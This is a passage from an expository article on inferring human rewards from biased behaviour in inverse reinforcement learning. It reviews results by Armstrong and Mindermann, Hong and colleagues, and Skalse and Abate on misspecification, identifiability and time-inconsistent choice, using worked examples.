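3. The pair in the last row differs from the correct one by two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite.

They also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the three in the middle rows. It has to specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how large each bias is, and they argue that her behaviour does not determine either. For example, anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible but hard to prove without a formal definition of a reasonable pair. Even without the conjecture, simplicity fails as a guide because of the two minus signs.

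One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language. In a language where a single character stood for the correct pair, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number are short.

Others have suggested counting running time as well as length. A reward function that gives 1 for whatever Alice does is slow, because it has to work out her action again for each option the planner considers. But a planner that recognises this kind of reward function can save time by working out her action only once, and the planner that ignores rewards takes no extra time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three middle rows, but it would still allow mixtures that use one of those pairs in some situations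 and another in the rest.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, and the paper calls these normative assumptions. The model of Alice contains several. One is that she tends to choose what seems better to her at the time, which rules out planners that aim for the worst outcome. Another is that any time inconsistency is hyperbolic.

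Researchers can also use a known reward to decide between explanations that fit Alice's behaviour equally well. If they pay her to reach a particular place, they can observe how she plans, much as Ghosal and colleagues did in their calibration phase. They must assume that she is pursuing the payment and that she makes the same kinds of mistakes when choosing her dinner.

Alice's regret is also evidence, if we assume that what she says the next morning reflects her preferences better than her choice at the shop door. That assumption seems reasonable for doughnuts, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

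How a person reaches a decision can also help reveal what they want. In the paper's example, a poker player with a strong hand matches her opponent's bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two decision procedures lead to the same action but use different information. To tell them apart, we would have to know what the variables in the procedure mean, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

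Researchers have also tried to learn biases from data, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) describe in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) improved reward inference by learning what a person mistakenly believes about the effects of their actions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases of any kind from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. The no-free-lunch result would suggest the same, since a learned planner needs a starting assumption, such as that people are nearly rational, which the data cannot supply.

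### How accurate the model must be

No model of Alice will ever be exact. Hong and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is a possible person whose behaviour almost matches the model, but for whom the reward inferred from those data has a squared error of more than half the maximum.

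A dial that a person can set anywhere from 0 to 1 illustrates their construction. Someone who prefers settings near 0 behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except in one interval near 1 that is $10^{-12}$ wide. The person is a billion times as likely to choose a setting in that interval as the model predicts, but still does so less than once in 1,000 choices. If the only recorded choice falls there, the system infers a preference for 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the recorded data has to coincide exactly with the person's departure from the model.

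They also prove a more encouraging result, under two conditions. A single set of reward parameters $\theta$ must fit the data best, and the probability of each action must be strongly log-concave. This means that the action's log-probability, plotted against the parameters, forms a single hill with a curvature of at least some constant $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

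where $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the person's true parameters and behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model and $\tilde\theta$ is what the system infers. The bound is linear in the squared error. With $c = 2$, a divergence of 0.04 limits the typical error to 0.2. To halve that limit to 0.1, the divergence must fall to 0.01, a quarter of its previous value.

Beth does not satisfy the log-concavity condition. If the doughnut's rewards stay the same and the café's total varies, still split equally between arrival and afterwards, Beth takes the short route and eats a doughnut when the total is below about 6.3 points. From 6.3 to 20.6, she takes the longer route to avoid temptation. Above 20.6, she takes the short route again because she knows she will resist. The probability of the short route therefore falls and then rises as the café's total increases, giving it two peaks, whereas a log-concave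 function can have only one. Hong and colleagues found a similar counterexample in a simple navigation task, so developers cannot assume the condition holds.

The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. In simulated grids, some demonstrators were short-sighted and others underestimated how often they would slip off course. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as these biases got smaller. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed they were skilled could infer the wrong position for the pad. The estimated position improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the assumed model.

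Each of these experiments had only one unknown number to infer, either the value of a goal or the position of the pad. The better models in the human experiment were also made by blending in the right answer. Researchers who add known biases to a model one at a time may not move so directly towards the truth.

### When a tiny error reverses the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure errors differently. Doubling every reward can produce a large squared distance without changing what the person wants, and two reward functions separated by a very small squared distance can still call for opposite actions. Their measure, STARC, ignores differences that do not affect how a reward function ranks policies. The distance is 0 if two reward functions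 rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in reverse, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

By this measure, the standard models that allow for noisy choices cannot guarantee an accurate reward if the observed behaviour changes even slightly. With $b$ at 1, someone chooses the café 50.25% of the time if they value it 0.01 points above the doughnut, and 49.75% of the time if they value it 0.01 points below. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This example involves very weak preferences, but Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains when all the candidate reward functions have the same overall size.

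A slightly wrong discount rate can be just as damaging. Suppose a traveller can reach a town directly or through a village, and the village route is worth 5 points more. Now add 900 points for reaching the village and subtract 1,000 from the next step. For a traveller whose discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.9, the changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If the system assumes 0.91, the village route loses 10 points and becomes worse than the direct one. The traveller's behaviour fits both reward functions equally well, but the system would recommend a different route under each. The paper proves that any error in the discount rate or in the model of how actions change the world, however small, can put the inferred reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated one.

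This was surprising given the same researchers' earlier work. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) had considered only whether an inferred reward was exactly equivalent to the true one, and presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a similar reward. That paper also shows that a model of perfectly optimal choice tolerates no misspecification. The Boltzmann model does better, identifying the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions most often in every situation. Alice breaks this condition at the shop door. With unlimited data, a wrong $b$ does no harm because it only rescales the rewards.

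| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Squared distance between reward parameters | Difference in how rewards rank policies |
| One reward fits best? | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Scope of the guarantee | Average over datasets | Every reward function under consideration |
| Main condition on behaviour | Strong log-concavity | Continuity, or indifference to changes that cancel out |
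| Result | Error shrinks with a better model | A tiny model error can ruin the inference |

Both sets of theorems can be true. Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually fit real data equally well, and that log-concavity is an opaque condition. But their results concern the worst case. In the traveller example, the damage depends on a bonus and a penalty each about 200 times as large as the original difference between the routes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such reward functions might help, provided the true one is not excluded. Steady improvement is a reasonable hope when the unknown is a single number, such as the position of a landing pad, but the linear bound offers little reassurance for a neural network that can represent almost any reward.

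Even a perfect model of a bias can leave the reward ambiguous. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, with the example of someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising. The first row below gives the rewards in their example, and the second gives different rewards that fit the same behaviour. Going home is worth 0 in both.

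| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Effects afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Wants only the membership | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A naive person with $k = 1$ values buying at 1 point in both rows. In the first row the person plans to exercise, so the value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3. In the second it is the 1 point for the membership. Once inside the gym, the person values exercising at −1 in both rows. The two reward functions therefore predict identical behaviour at every $b$. But without discounting, buying the membership and exercising is worth 13 points in the first row and −1 in the second. An assistant that knew exactly how this person discounts the future still couldn't tell from their behaviour whether to encourage them to exercise.

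### What a known bias can reveal

A bias can also make behaviour more informative about reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* that a system can sometimes infer the reward better from an irrational person than from an optimal one, if it knows what kind of irrationality the person has.

Alice's case shows how this can happen. Suppose the system knows the doughnut's rewards and how Alice discounts, and she makes no random mistakes. If a fully rational person chose the café, the system would learn only that the café is worth more than the doughnut's total of 2 points. Alice's choices set both a higher lower limit and an upper limit. She chooses the café from a distance, so it must be worth more than about 5 points, and she gives in to the doughnut at the door, so the café must be worth less than about 20.6. The same choices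 would mislead a system that assumed she was rational, so the benefit depends on having the right model.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) finds a similar contrast for people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying different film genres. For one of the two kinds of learner it considers, the average loss per choice from mistakes falls to zero. In the simplest setting, where choices do not affect later options, a system can do nearly as well as this person by predicting that their latest choice is the best one. If the person loses 100 points in total over 10,000 choices, the system loses at most 101. But no method can guarantee recovering the full reward function, because someone who settles on thrillers might like comedies almost as much or hate them.

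The other kind of learner comes to know the true rewards but continues to make Boltzmann-rational choices. This person keeps watching some comedies, and how often they do so reveals how much they like them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimates based on these frequencies approach the true rewards, given $b$ and the sum of the rewards.

Neither guarantee applies to Alice, because she does not learn from her mistakes and her choices at the shop door are not just noisy versions of what is best for her. A system that treated her latest choice as the best one would keep recommending doughnuts.
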